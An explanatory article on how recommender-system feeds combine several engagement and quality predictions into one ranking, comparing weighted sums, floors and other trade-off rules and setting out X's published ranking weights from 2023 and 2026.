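# Combining conflicting goals in one ranking system: weights, trade-offs and user check-ins

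## How a feed turns several predictions into one order

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user. Social networks, video sites, music services and news apps all run one, and users see its output as a feed. The people who build a feed want users to stay and to come back tomorrow, they want the posts to be worth reading, and they would rather not spread scams or abuse. Some also want users to be better off for having looked. One post can serve one of these goals and damage another, but the feed has to put all posts in a single order. To do this, most large systems predict several ways in which the user might react to a post, multiply each prediction by a number (its weight), and add up the results.

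### One post on its way to the screen

Suppose a cyclist posts a guide to fixing a slipping chain. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes the steps the guide would go through on Explore, the part of Instagram where people look for new things. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) identifies a very similar design as the common pattern across the industry.

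Before any ranking happens, moderation removes posts that break the platform's rules. Next comes retrieval. Explore has billions of items to choose from and cannot score them all while the user waits, so several cheap methods each pull out some hundreds of candidates. One method takes whatever is trending. Another looks for posts similar to ones the user has liked or saved. There is also a pair of neural networks: one turns the user into a list of numbers, the other does the same for each post, and Meta trains the pair so that the two lists lie close together when the user is likely to engage with the post. (The post's list does not depend on who is looking, so Meta can compute it in advance, which is most of the appeal.)

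The guide is now one of a few thousand candidates. A light model cuts these to about 100; Meta trains it to guess which posts the next, heavier model would rank near the top. The heavy model then estimates, for this user and this post, the probability of a click, a like, a press of the "see less" button and so on. Meta's name for the formula that combines these estimates is the value model:

Score = W(click) × P(click) + W(like) × P(like) − W(see less) × P(see less) + …

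The table below compares the guide with a competing item, a celebrity story with a teasing headline. The probabilities are illustrative. A click has weight 1 and a "see less" has weight 5. The last two columns differ only in the weight on a like.

| Post | P(click) | P(like) | P(see less) | Score, like weight 2 | Score, like weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle guide | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
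| Celebrity teaser | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

At a like weight of 2 the guide scores 0.12 + 2 × 0.06 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.19 and loses. At 4 it wins. The user has not changed and neither have the predictions. The order flips at a like weight of 3.25, and doubling all three weights would do nothing, because only their ratios matter: a like weight of 2 against a click weight of 1 means that one extra percentage point of like probability raises the score as much as two extra points of click probability. Whether a like really is worth two clicks is not something the arithmetic can settle. (A weighted sum is also only one possible trade-off rule. A designer could instead set a floor under one goal and maximise another.)

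A re-ranking step can then change the order set by the scores. It can move down posts that a classifier marks as potentially harmful, and it can apply rules to the whole list, such as never showing the same author twice in a row. If the cyclist also wrote the post directly above the guide, the guide moves down regardless of its score.

Real value models are longer than this one. Meta's public description of the Facebook feed mentions over 100 prediction models, which draw on thousands of signals. Some predictions, such as that the user will hide or report a post, lower the post's position. Platforms often have no single weight for a like, because the influence of each prediction also varies from person to person. A probable like counts for more with someone who uses the button a lot than with someone who never does.

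Weights also affect only the posts that retrieval selects, because the others never get a score. Since Meta trains its retrieval networks to predict engagement, a goal that appears only in the value model can affect only the order of posts that retrieval has already filtered partly for clickability.

### What a platform can measure

A value model can only add up things that somebody has measured or predicted. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) has the most useful way of sorting these. It reports on a day-long workshop with 18 participants, most of them from large platforms, and uses six categories, illustrated here with the bicycle guide.

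| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action a user takes on an item, including time spent on it | She clicks on the guide and reads for two minutes |
| Retention | Whether a user actively chooses to use the platform, e.g. daily active users | She opens the app again tomorrow |
| Quality score | A rating of the item that is the same for every viewer | A paid rater marks the guide as informative |
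| Item-level survey | An answer to a question about one item | She says the guide was worth her time |
| User-level survey | An answer about her overall experience or attitude | She says she is satisfied with the app |
| User control | A setting that changes what she sees in future | She follows the cyclist, or presses "see less" |

The borders between these categories are a little arbitrary. A like also changes what a user sees later, but Cunningham and colleagues count it as engagement because other users can see it. Pressing "see less" is a control, yet Instagram's value model includes the predicted probability of that press along with the predicted click. Current controls include the "Not Interested" and "Tune Your Algorithm" options in Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* and the newest-first "Following" view in Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*.

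The categories differ greatly in how much data they yield and whose data it is. Stray and colleagues say engagement data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than surveys and paid ratings. They define engagement as behaviour "thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders", so a click is only evidence of value. A small fraction of users also produces most of the clicks. Survey answers are scarce, but the platform can send surveys to a random sample of users, which partly makes up for the scarcity. Platforms also train models on these answers to predict how everyone else would have responded, and those predictions can enter the score like any other.

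The table has no separate row for wellbeing, meaning how a person's life or state of mind is going. If a platform measures it at all, it uses a user-level survey.

### Four things "maximise" can mean

People often say that a platform "maximises engagement". Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could be a claim about any of four levels:

- The value function: the predictions that go into the score, such as the probability of a click.
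- The launch test: the numbers a team compares when deciding whether to release a change, usually after an experiment of one or two weeks. Typical ones are the change in clicks, in quality, or in impressions (an impression is one showing of one item to one user).
- The holdback comparison: the difference, typically over six to twelve months, between ordinary users and a randomly chosen holdout group that did not get the new features. Companies use this to judge teams.
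- The topline goal: company-wide totals such as daily active users or revenue.

In a well-run company, the ranking weights serve higher-level goals. At Instagram, for example, engineers choose a goal metric and set limits on how far certain other metrics may fall. A search procedure called Bayesian optimisation then tests different weights on live users, which Meta says can take more than a month. Replaying past data is quicker, but it requires offline results that closely track online ones. The weights are therefore a way to move a metric that need not appear in the ranking formula, so a platform could rank by predicted clicks even if nobody in charge cared about clicks.

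The levels can conflict. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in the ranking function; the terms that mattered most were penalties on clickbait and on pages stuffed with advertising. After one month these users were more active by most measures, with impressions up by around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than other users. A team looking at a launch test would have concluded that the penalties reduced activity, when a long enough holdback would have shown the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month figure from an archive of internal Facebook documents and the two-year result from a 2023 book. They give no size for the later decline, so this case shouldn't be relied on for anything beyond the change of sign. That change matters because holdbacks usually last six to twelve months, which might not have been long enough to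 detect it.

### Why predicted engagement won

Early recommenders asked people what they liked. GroupLens, which filtered posts on the Usenet discussion forum in the 1990s, asked users to rate each post with one keystroke, and Netflix asked for star ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes how hard it was to get people to rate everything they read or watched, and how designers turned instead to clicks and purchases, which users supply without being asked.

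Besides being convenient, ranking by predicted engagement led people to use platforms more than a chronological feed did. Several platforms tested this by giving some users a more or less chronological feed, with the newest posts first. In a 2018 Facebook test, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. The best-known experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. According to Cunningham and colleagues, time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and they had roughly 38% fewer impressions per day, according to a 2022 paper.

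These effects are large for ranking experiments, but they do not isolate the effect of engagement prediction. The comparison group in each case had the full production ranking, with all its quality terms, and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some quality filters and diversity rules. The experiments also measured only viewers, so they could not detect changes in people's posting when all their friends change feeds. The published figures cover time and impressions. The workshop participants reported that retention also falls in their own companies' long-running tests, which is decent evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

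Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil content on Facebook. It left polarisation and political knowledge about the same.

The feeds described above have since changed. *Bonsai* (2025), a paper on feeds that users shape themselves, still describes most platforms as ranking by predicted engagement, but it relies on the same Twitter and Meta experiments. Newer measurements show a weaker effect in the same direction. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that paid nearly 5,000 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised an index of engagement by 0.14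 standard deviations. Of those who switched, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed lowered the index by 0.06 standard deviations, though the confidence interval just includes zero. The index is based on survey answers rather than the platform's logs, and about 15% of participants did not stick to their assigned feed, so we should expect a weaker result than Meta's even if the true effects were similar.

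*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports a simulation in which a chronological feed reduced retweets by an average of 1.5 per user, though it increased them in about a third of months. Ranked feeds still appear to hold attention better on average, but the 20% figure is not a reliable estimate for any feed running today.

### When engagement and wellbeing part ways

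If engagement-ranked feeds bring people back, one might think that people are simply getting what they want. Sometimes they are. Tom Cunningham, the first author of the workshop paper, separates five attributes of content that help to show when:

- Engaging: this user is likely to click, comment, share and so on.
- Retentive: seeing the item makes this user more likely to keep using the platform. Nobody can observe this directly, so platforms have to infer it from experiments.
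- High-quality: the item does well on some standard that does not depend on the viewer, such as an accurate headline.
- Sensitive: the item might offend or do harm, as with nudity, abuse, hate speech or extreme partisanship.
- Preferred: the user says, when asked, that she wants more like it.

Engagement measures people's immediate reaction to a post. For a joke or a photograph of a friend's baby, that reaction reflects most of the post's value, so people are probably glad to have seen the posts they engage with. But the value of an article with an enticing headline only becomes clear after the click, sometimes long after. Ranking by clicks therefore favours whatever looks best beforehand, which gives false or exaggerated claims an advantage because their writers can make them as intriguing as they like.

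With clickbait of this sort, the user's interest and the company's long-run interest mostly align, but the short-run numbers are misleading. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

Engagement and quality can both correlate positively with retention while correlating negatively with each other. Suppose all three are scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Retentiveness has a correlation of 0.5 with engagement and 0.2 with quality, and engagement and quality have a correlation of −0.3 (again, illustrative numbers). The best linear prediction of retentiveness then gives engagement a weight of (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.62 and quality a weight of (0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.38. Quality's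 weight is nearly twice its correlation of 0.2 because good posts tend to be less clickable, so the correlation alone understates how much quality adds among equally clickable posts. A company that cared only about retention would therefore still want a quality term in its value model.

Sensitive content is a harder case because it is often engaging and, in Cunningham's account, cutting it often reduces retention too. A longer experiment does not help, because long-run retention may be higher when the platform shows the posts that the company is uneasy about. If the platform shows fewer of them, it does so for some other reason, such as conscience, advertisers or regulators, and accepts lower usage.

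Asking users does not reliably settle the matter either. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them, which suggests that surveys could help. But Cunningham also describes platforms being disappointed to find that users say fairly positive things about sensitive posts and rate misinformation as informative. The workshop participants reported that survey answers usually correlate with quality scores, but also that they tried different wordings until they found questions whose answers did, so some of the correlation comes from how they chose the questions.

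None of the five attributes is wellbeing, and a post can do well on all of them and still be part of a long late-night session. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Gauthier and colleagues asked about life satisfaction and found no significant effect from switching X's algorithm on or off. Feeds may still affect wellbeing, because experiments on individual viewers miss effects that work through their friends or the people who write the posts. But a team that tried to choose its weights by tracking wellbeing in a two-week launch test would mostly be measuring noise.

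## Weighted sums, constraints and other trade-off rules

Different trade-off rules can put the same posts in different orders, and three posts are enough to show this. Suppose a feed must choose what to show next and has two predictions for each candidate: engagement, and benefit, meaning how much better off the user would be for having seen the post. Both run from 0 to 1. (Predicting benefit is much harder than that sentence makes it sound. Assume for now that somebody has managed it.)

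| Post | Engagement | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 1.0 |

Post A could be the celebrity teaser from the previous section, post B the bicycle guide, and post C a reminder to test the smoke alarm. Nobody likes or shares post C, but it does some good.

### Which posts are worth considering

An option is Pareto-optimal when no other option is better on one objective without being worse on another. All three posts are Pareto-optimal. No other post matches A's engagement or C's benefit. Replacing B with A gains 0.6 engagement but loses 0.4 benefit, and replacing B with C gains 0.6 benefit but loses 0.4 engagement. A fourth post with engagement 0.3 and benefit 0.4 would not be Pareto-optimal, because B has the same benefit and more engagement.

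The Pareto test removes options that nobody should want, but it doesn't rank the rest, which form the Pareto front. *Multiobjective Optimization*, a textbook chapter on engineering design, points out that anyone who picks one option from the front has indirectly chosen a single objective. A feed has to pick, so it always has such an objective, even if nobody wrote it down.

### Why no weights put B first

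Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can make them sum to 1, with w on engagement and 1 − w on benefit. Then A scores w, C scores 1 − w, and B scores 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4. At least one of w and 1 − w is 0.5 or more, so A or C beats B for any non-negative weights.

B comes second when w is above 0.6 or below 0.4, and last when w is between those values. So a team that sets the weights nearly equal because it wants balanced posts will rank the only balanced post last.

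On the graph, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The best post is the last one this line touches as it slides outwards. That is always A or C, because B lies on the inner side of the straight line joining them. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) gives the general rule that straight lines of equal score can't be tangent to the non-convex parts of a front, which here means the parts that sag inwards. If B scored 0.55 on both objectives, it would lie outside the line from A to C, and any w between 0.45 and 0.55 would put it first.

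### Rules that can choose the compromise

Here is what several other rules do with the same posts.

| Rule | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A and C tie |
| Most engagement, with benefit of at least 0.3 | excluded | 0.4 | 0 | B |
| Smallest worst shortfall from (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | B |
| Engagement × benefit | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | B |
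| Benefit first, engagement only to break ties | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | C |

A floor, or constraint, excludes every post below a set level of benefit and ranks the rest by engagement. In this example, any floor above 0 and up to 0.4 puts B first. *Multiobjective Optimization* recommends floors (which it calls the epsilon-constraint method) over weighted sums, partly because floors can reach the sagging parts of the front and partly because people can understand a number that is a level of the objective itself.

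But a floor also treats a benefit of 0.29 as unacceptable and a benefit of 0.31 as no worse than 1.0. Sometimes no option meets every limit. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) gives the example of a traveller who wants a hotel room under $100 and within 5 kilometres of the city centre when no such room exists. The usual fix is to relax one of the limits, but somebody then has to make a trade-off to decide which one.

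The third row shows the Chebyshev rule, which measures how far each post falls short of an ideal point, here (1, 1), that no real post reaches. It multiplies the post's shortfall on each objective by a weight and keeps only the largest result. The post with the smallest such result comes first. B falls short by 0.6 on both objectives, while A and C each fall short by 1.0 on one. B stays first while the weight on the engagement shortfall is between 0.375 and 0.625 (again with weights summing to 1). Above that range A comes first, and below it C does.

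Someone still has to choose the weights for the Chebyshev rule, but they can select options on every part of the front. *Multi-objective variational curves* (2023) states a theorem for two objectives that an option is weakly Pareto-optimal if and only if some pair of positive Chebyshev weights selects it. "Weakly" means that no other option is better on both objectives. Suppose we add a post with engagement 0.9 and benefit 0.4. It is plainly better than B, yet with equal weights the two tie because both have a worst shortfall of 0.6. A designer who uses the rule needs a tie-breaker for such cases.

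The Chebyshev rule's extra reach also doesn't help if the objectives barely conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses the rule to balance two objectives in an automated search for better agent harnesses, the software around a language model that lets it carry out tasks. On one of its benchmarks, only two harnesses were Pareto-optimal in the early rounds, and by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives, so any weighted sum with positive weights would also have picked it.

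Multiplying the scores assumes that neither objective has value without the other. A post with no benefit scores zero however engaging it is. Proportional changes count equally, so doubling engagement exactly makes up for halving benefit. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, this rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the scores' logarithms, with exponents as the weights. The curves of equal score are hyperbolas, which bend towards the origin and can touch some points that a straight line misses. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*, which uses an objective with curves of this shape, notes that they still miss others. If the posts were instead A = (1, 0.1), B = (0.3, 0.3) and C = (0.1, 1), no exponents would put B first, but the Chebyshev rule with equal weights still would.

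Negative scores also cause problems. If a post would bore the user and leave her worse off, its two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

Lexicographic ordering, in the last row of the table, sorts by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary does with letters. This assumes that no amount of engagement can make up for any loss of benefit. A post with benefit 0.401 and no engagement would rank above a post with benefit 0.400 and perfect engagement. Since predictions with several decimal places almost never tie, the lower objective has almost no influence. Designers can avoid this by rounding benefit into a few broad bands, but this creates arbitrary jumps at the edges.

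Giving one goal absolute priority over the others is too extreme for most purposes as a complete ranking rule, but a coarse version is common. When a platform removes rule-breaking posts before scoring, it gives compliance with the rules absolute priority over everything in the value model.

### What changes over many posts

The case against the weighted sum looks much weaker when the feed makes more than one choice. If the feed alternates between A and C, the user gets an average of 0.5 engagement and 0.5 benefit per post, which is more of both than she would get if it always showed her B.

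The effect of a floor also depends on whether it applies to each post or to the average. If every post must have a benefit of at least 0.3, the feed shows B and averages 0.4 on both engagement and benefit. If only the average must reach 0.3, the feed can show A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, which gives 0.7 engagement and 0.3 benefit. The per-post floor therefore adds 0.1 of benefit but loses 0.3 of engagement. A mix of 60% A and 40% C would add the same benefit and lose only 0.1 of engagement.

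Cunningham (2023), in *Thinking About Tradeoffs?*, works out the shape of the trade-off for a feed that selects many items. Suppose each item has two predictions that follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of ρ. The predictions are accurate on average, and the value of the selection is just the sum over its items. The feed scores each item as engagement + w × benefit and shows a fixed share of the highest scorers. With both predictions scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the totals are proportional to:

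Engagement = (1 + wρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

Benefit = (w + ρ) / √(1 + w² + 2wρ)

As w varies, these totals trace out part of an ellipse. An ellipse bulges outwards everywhere, so a weighted sum can reach every point on the front, and the problem with B disappears. The table gives some values, where 1 is the most any selection could achieve on that objective and 0 is what a random selection would give.

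| Correlation between engagement and benefit | Totals with no weight on benefit | Totals with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | engagement 1.00, benefit 0.80 | engagement 0.95, benefit 0.95 |
| 0 | engagement 1.00, benefit 0 | engagement 0.71, benefit 0.71 |
| −0.3 | engagement 1.00, benefit −0.30 | engagement 0.59, benefit 0.59 |

In the first row, the choice of weights hardly matters because most posts that are good on one objective are good on the other. Cunningham calls this a tight trade-off. In the last row, ignoring benefit leaves users worse off than a random selection would. A team would therefore do well to check how strongly its predictions correlate before arguing about weights.

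Real predictions are not exactly normal, but Cunningham's simulations with several other distributions still give fronts that bulge outwards, though they are egg-shaped rather than elliptical. The distribution matters more for a single choice. The post *fat tails discourage compromise*, on the forum LessWrong, compares options whose two qualities are both normal with options whose qualities are both lognormal (mostly small values and a few enormous ones). The front bulges outwards for the normal options but sags inwards for the lognormal ones, as it does around B.

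Averages can mislead too. Showing A to half the users and C to the other half also averages (0.5, 0.5), but half the users then get no benefit. A notification, or the one video that starts playing when the app opens, is a single choice with no later posts to balance it. The argument from averages is convincing for a long feed seen by one person, but much less so elsewhere.

Cunningham also argues that companies have more flexibility in trading off goals at higher levels of the organization. Even if neither the video team nor the messaging team can increase benefit much by changing its own weights, the company may be able to increase it by moving engineers from one team to the other. His argument is geometric, and he says he has not derived it formally. If he is right, changing ranking weights may have a fairly small effect even when a company sincerely changes its goals.

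### From a floor to a weight and back

When the front bulges outwards, setting a floor is equivalent to choosing a weight. In the uncorrelated case from the table, the totals lie on the circle engagement² + benefit² = 1. A team that maximizes engagement while requiring benefit of at least 0.6 gets engagement of 0.8. It would get the same totals if it instead ranked by engagement + 0.75 × benefit, with no floor.

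The 0.75 is the floor's Lagrange multiplier. The constrained problem can be written as a single score, engagement + μ × (benefit − 0.6), and the multiplier is the μ at which the highest-scoring selection just meets the floor. It measures how much engagement is lost per unit of benefit gained, so raising the floor from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers engagement by about 0.0075. A floor of 0.8 would have a multiplier of 1.33, so each further unit of benefit reduces engagement by more as the floor rises.

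The two descriptions stop matching when the supply of posts changes. Suppose good posts become scarcer and the spread of the benefit predictions shrinks by a fifth. A team that keeps its weight at 0.75 will see benefit fall from 0.6 to 0.41, while engagement rises slightly to 0.86. A team that keeps its floor at 0.6 will have to raise the weight to 1.42, and its engagement will fall from 0.8 to 0.66. Fixing the weight makes benefit absorb the shock, and fixing the floor makes engagement absorb it. (A platform can also adjust a multiplier repeatedly in response to survey answers, which a later section covers.)

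One direction of the link between floors and weights holds even without a smooth curve. Everett proved this in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963), and Brooks and Geoffrion restate it in a paper from the RAND Corporation. If we set a floor at the level of benefit reached by the option with the highest weighted sum, that option also has the most engagement of all those that meet the floor. This is because any option with at least as much benefit and more engagement would have had a higher weighted sum.

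The other half can fail, as the three posts show. A floor of 0.3 selects B, but no multiplier does. With a score of engagement + μ × benefit, A scores 1, B scores 0.4 + 0.4μ and C scores μ. A leads until μ reaches 1, where B scores only 0.8, and C leads after that. The selected post's benefit therefore jumps from 0 to 1, skipping B's 0.4. Everett acknowledges in his abstract that the method won't always find a solution, but that any solution it does find is a true one. *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* (1968) identifies the gap for yes-or-no choices, where multipliers can produce an optimal solution only if it is an extreme point, meaning a corner of the convex region that contains all the options. Showing a post is a yes-or-no choice. With one slot to fill, the gap can be as wide as the one between A and C, but over thousands of slots it usually becomes negligible.

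### Why a weight does not measure importance

A weight shows how important a company considers a goal only if you know the units in which the goal is measured. Suppose a company publishes a value model that gives benefit a weight of 0.01 and engagement a weight of 1. If its analysts measure benefit from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, these weights produce exactly the same order as equal weights did before. If they had changed the units and left the weight at 1, C would have scored 100, B 40.4 and A 1, and benefit would have outweighed everything else, even though the company's opinion of benefit hadn't changed.

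A large weight also has little effect if the predictions it multiplies barely vary. If the probability of a share only varies between 0.001 and 0.003 from post to post, a share weight of 10 can change the score by at most 0.02. If the probability of a click varies between 0.05 and 0.35, a click weight of 1 can change the score by 0.30, fifteen times as much. In Cunningham's model, the weight on benefit affects the selection only through its product with the standard deviation of the benefit predictions.

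Decision analysts have long built this into their definition of a weight. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University, defines the weight on an attribute as the utility of an outcome that has the best level of that attribute and the worst level of the other. Both levels are ones that the analyst picked. If "best" means a post that helps someone for an afternoon, benefit will get a small weight, and if it means a post that gets them to see a doctor in time, it will get a large one. Asking people "how important is benefit to you?" therefore has no definite answer. A better question is how much engagement they would give up to go from one stated level of benefit to another. (Later sections look at asking users for weights and at fitting weights to data.)

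Multiplying scores avoids the problem with units, because measuring benefit from 0 to 100 multiplies every product by 100 and leaves the order unchanged. But the order does depend on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every engagement and benefit score gives A and C a score of 2 × 1 = 2, while B scores 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 and drops to last place.

### When adding up matches what a person wants

Even with well-chosen units, a weighted sum can only represent some kinds of preference. The classic treatment is Raiffa and Keeney (1975), in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. The condition they work with is additive independence, and Panchal's notes explain how to test for it with two coin tosses. Take two attributes and two levels of each:

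- The first toss gives either high engagement with high benefit, or low engagement with low benefit.
- The second toss gives either high engagement with low benefit, or low engagement with high benefit.

Both tosses offer a 50% chance of high engagement and a 50% chance of high benefit. They differ only in how the levels are paired. If a person is indifferent between the two tosses for all levels of both attributes, the attributes are additively independent for her. The theorem is that an additive score represents her preferences if and only if the attributes are additively independent for her.

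Feeds easily violate this condition. Suppose one attribute is what a user has just seen (nine jokes or nine assorted posts) and the other is what she sees next (a joke or the bicycle guide). The first coin toss gives her either a tenth joke in a row or the guide after assorted posts. The second gives her either the guide after nine jokes or a joke after assorted posts. Under any additive score, the two tosses have the same expected value. A user who is tired of jokes by the tenth will prefer the second toss, so no weights on separate posts can represent her preferences.

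A platform can avoid some of this by feeding recent history into its predictions, so that the predicted probability of a like drops after several jokes. That doesn't help if the system scores a whole batch of posts before she has seen any of them. Rules that apply to the whole list can do more. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, names re-ranking a finished list as probably the most common technique in research on balancing accuracy against goals such as diversity. He also describes calibration, which applies to the list as a whole rather than to any single item and tries to match its mix to the user's past tastes. If a third of the films she watches are comedies, about a third of her recommendations should be too.

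Additive independence can also fail within one post. Two posts might each have a 10% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a "see less". On the first, every "see less" comes from someone who clicked and felt cheated, while on the second, they all come from people who never clicked. The value model doesn't account for which reactions occur together, so it gives both posts the same score, though only the first looks like clickbait.

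A term for the combination can fix this. Panchal shows that under a weaker condition, where a person's preferences about gambles on one attribute don't depend on the level of the other, and vice versa, her utility has the form:

Utility = k₁ × engagement + k₂ × benefit + k₃ × engagement × benefit

If k₃ is positive, the attributes are complements: each is worth more when the other is present. With k₁ = k₂ = 0.2 and k₃ = 0.6, A and C score 0.2 and B scores 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.096 = 0.256, so B comes first. The extra term requires somebody to choose or estimate one more number. A model with 100 predictions has 4,950 possible pairs, which may be reason enough to leave most of them out.

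### Combining goals during training

The rules so far combine predictions during ranking. Designers can also combine goals earlier, while training a model, which changes what the weights mean.

At ranking time the models are already trained, and the weights only affect how the feed uses the models' predictions to sort items. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, call this kind of procedure exceedingly common in deployed systems. Engineers can change a weight and see a different feed the same day without retraining anything.

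Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. A network that predicts both clicks and survey answers has a loss for each, and the simplest way to train it is to minimise a weighted sum of the two. These weights affect how accurate each prediction becomes when the tasks compete for the same parameters. The ranking weights separately set how much a click is worth. If the network were big enough to predict both perfectly, the loss weights would not affect its predictions, but the ranking weights would matter as much as before.

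Some systems skip the separate predictions and train a model to output one ranking score, with several goals in its loss. In these systems, the loss weights set the trade-off, and changing them normally means retraining the model. *A Framework for Controllable Pareto Front Learning with Completed Scalarization Functions* (2023) explores a way to avoid retraining, in which a model learns to produce a matching solution for whatever preference weights it receives. But if the training combines the goals linearly, the model still can't cover the parts of the front that sag inwards.

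Multiple-gradient descent addresses a different problem, where training on one goal can undo progress on another. The gradient of a loss is the direction of parameter change that increases the loss fastest, so training takes small steps in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the click loss and (−2, 1) for the survey loss. Their sum is (−1, 1). A small step against that sum reduces the survey loss but increases the click loss, because the longer survey gradient dominates the sum.

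Multiple-gradient descent instead uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Here the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the average is (0.1, 0.3). A small step in the opposite direction reduces both losses at the same rate. The method recalculates the weights at every step and stops when the shortest average is zero, at which point no small change improves both losses.

This helps keep progress on one task from harming another, but the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 come entirely from the geometry of the gradients and don't reflect whether users would prefer a feed that better predicts clicks or one that better predicts survey answers. The method can also stop at many different points along the front, depending on where training started, and it provides no basis for choosing among them.

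## X's published ranking weights, 2023 and 2026

In 2023 Twitter published the formula it used to score posts. No major social media platform had done this before, according to Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The platform, now called X, published a new set of weights in August 2026. Both sets are for a value model like Instagram Explore's, and they give the actual numbers used in a large commercial feed, which are rarely public.

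### The 2023 table

Twitter released much of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023, but the code did not include the weights. Narayanan explains that engineers change the weights often, so Twitter stores them elsewhere and had to publish them separately. The values below date from April 2023. Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* and a guide by PostEverywhere, another marketing company, reproduce Twitter's figures.

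| Predicted action by this viewer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Retweet | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 |
| Open the author's profile and like or reply to something | 12 |
| Open the conversation and like or reply | 11 |
| Open the conversation and stay for two minutes | 10 |
| Watch at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Negative feedback ("show less often", block or mute) | −74 |
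| Report | −369 |

Twitter revised the table almost at once, before Narayanan wrote about it. In an early reading, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist quoted by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, put a reply at 27 retweets, double the figure above. The revision may have halved the weight of a reply, or the 27 may be a slip, because a reply is worth 27 likes in the later table.

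*Engagement Weight Calculator*, a guide to the 2023 formula, gives an example with made-up probabilities. A 20% chance of a like adds 0.10 to the score, and a 15% chance of opening the conversation and engaging adds 1.65. A 2% chance of negative feedback subtracts 1.48, nearly as much as the conversation prediction adds. Narayanan thought the heavy penalty was good for users because they could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they didn't want. He also liked that the formula didn't predict how long someone would pause on a post, because people stare at plenty of trashy content that they would never like or share.

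### The 2026 releases

In January 2026 X published the code of a rebuilt system. Its ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. X adapted it from Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The model uses a user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict what the user will do with each new post. According to PPC Land, X's engineers wrote that they had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. Musk promised updates every four weeks. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* noted that he had also promised to keep the 2023 code current and had not done so.

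X's project notes (X, 2026) describe a further release on 15 May, which included a version of the pipeline that outsiders could run. The release listed 19 predicted actions, four of them negative. The newsletter helloai went through the code and found no numerical weights, so outsiders could see which actions X counted but not how much each one mattered.

The proportions came on 13 August, the date that Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives for the file with the working weights. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), by the agency Foreground Digital, reproduces the fullest list:

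| Predicted action by this viewer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 each |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Share through the phone's own menu | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click | 0.4 |
| Open a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Expand a photo, open a video, watch a video properly, or click a quoted post | 0.05 each |
| Each second spent viewing the post | 0.004 |
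| Visit the author's profile | 0 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

Where the accounts overlap, these figures match those in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a separate walk-through of the code, and those that Business Insider reported and Social Media Today repeated. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists the number of predictions as about 60, so the list here is probably incomplete.

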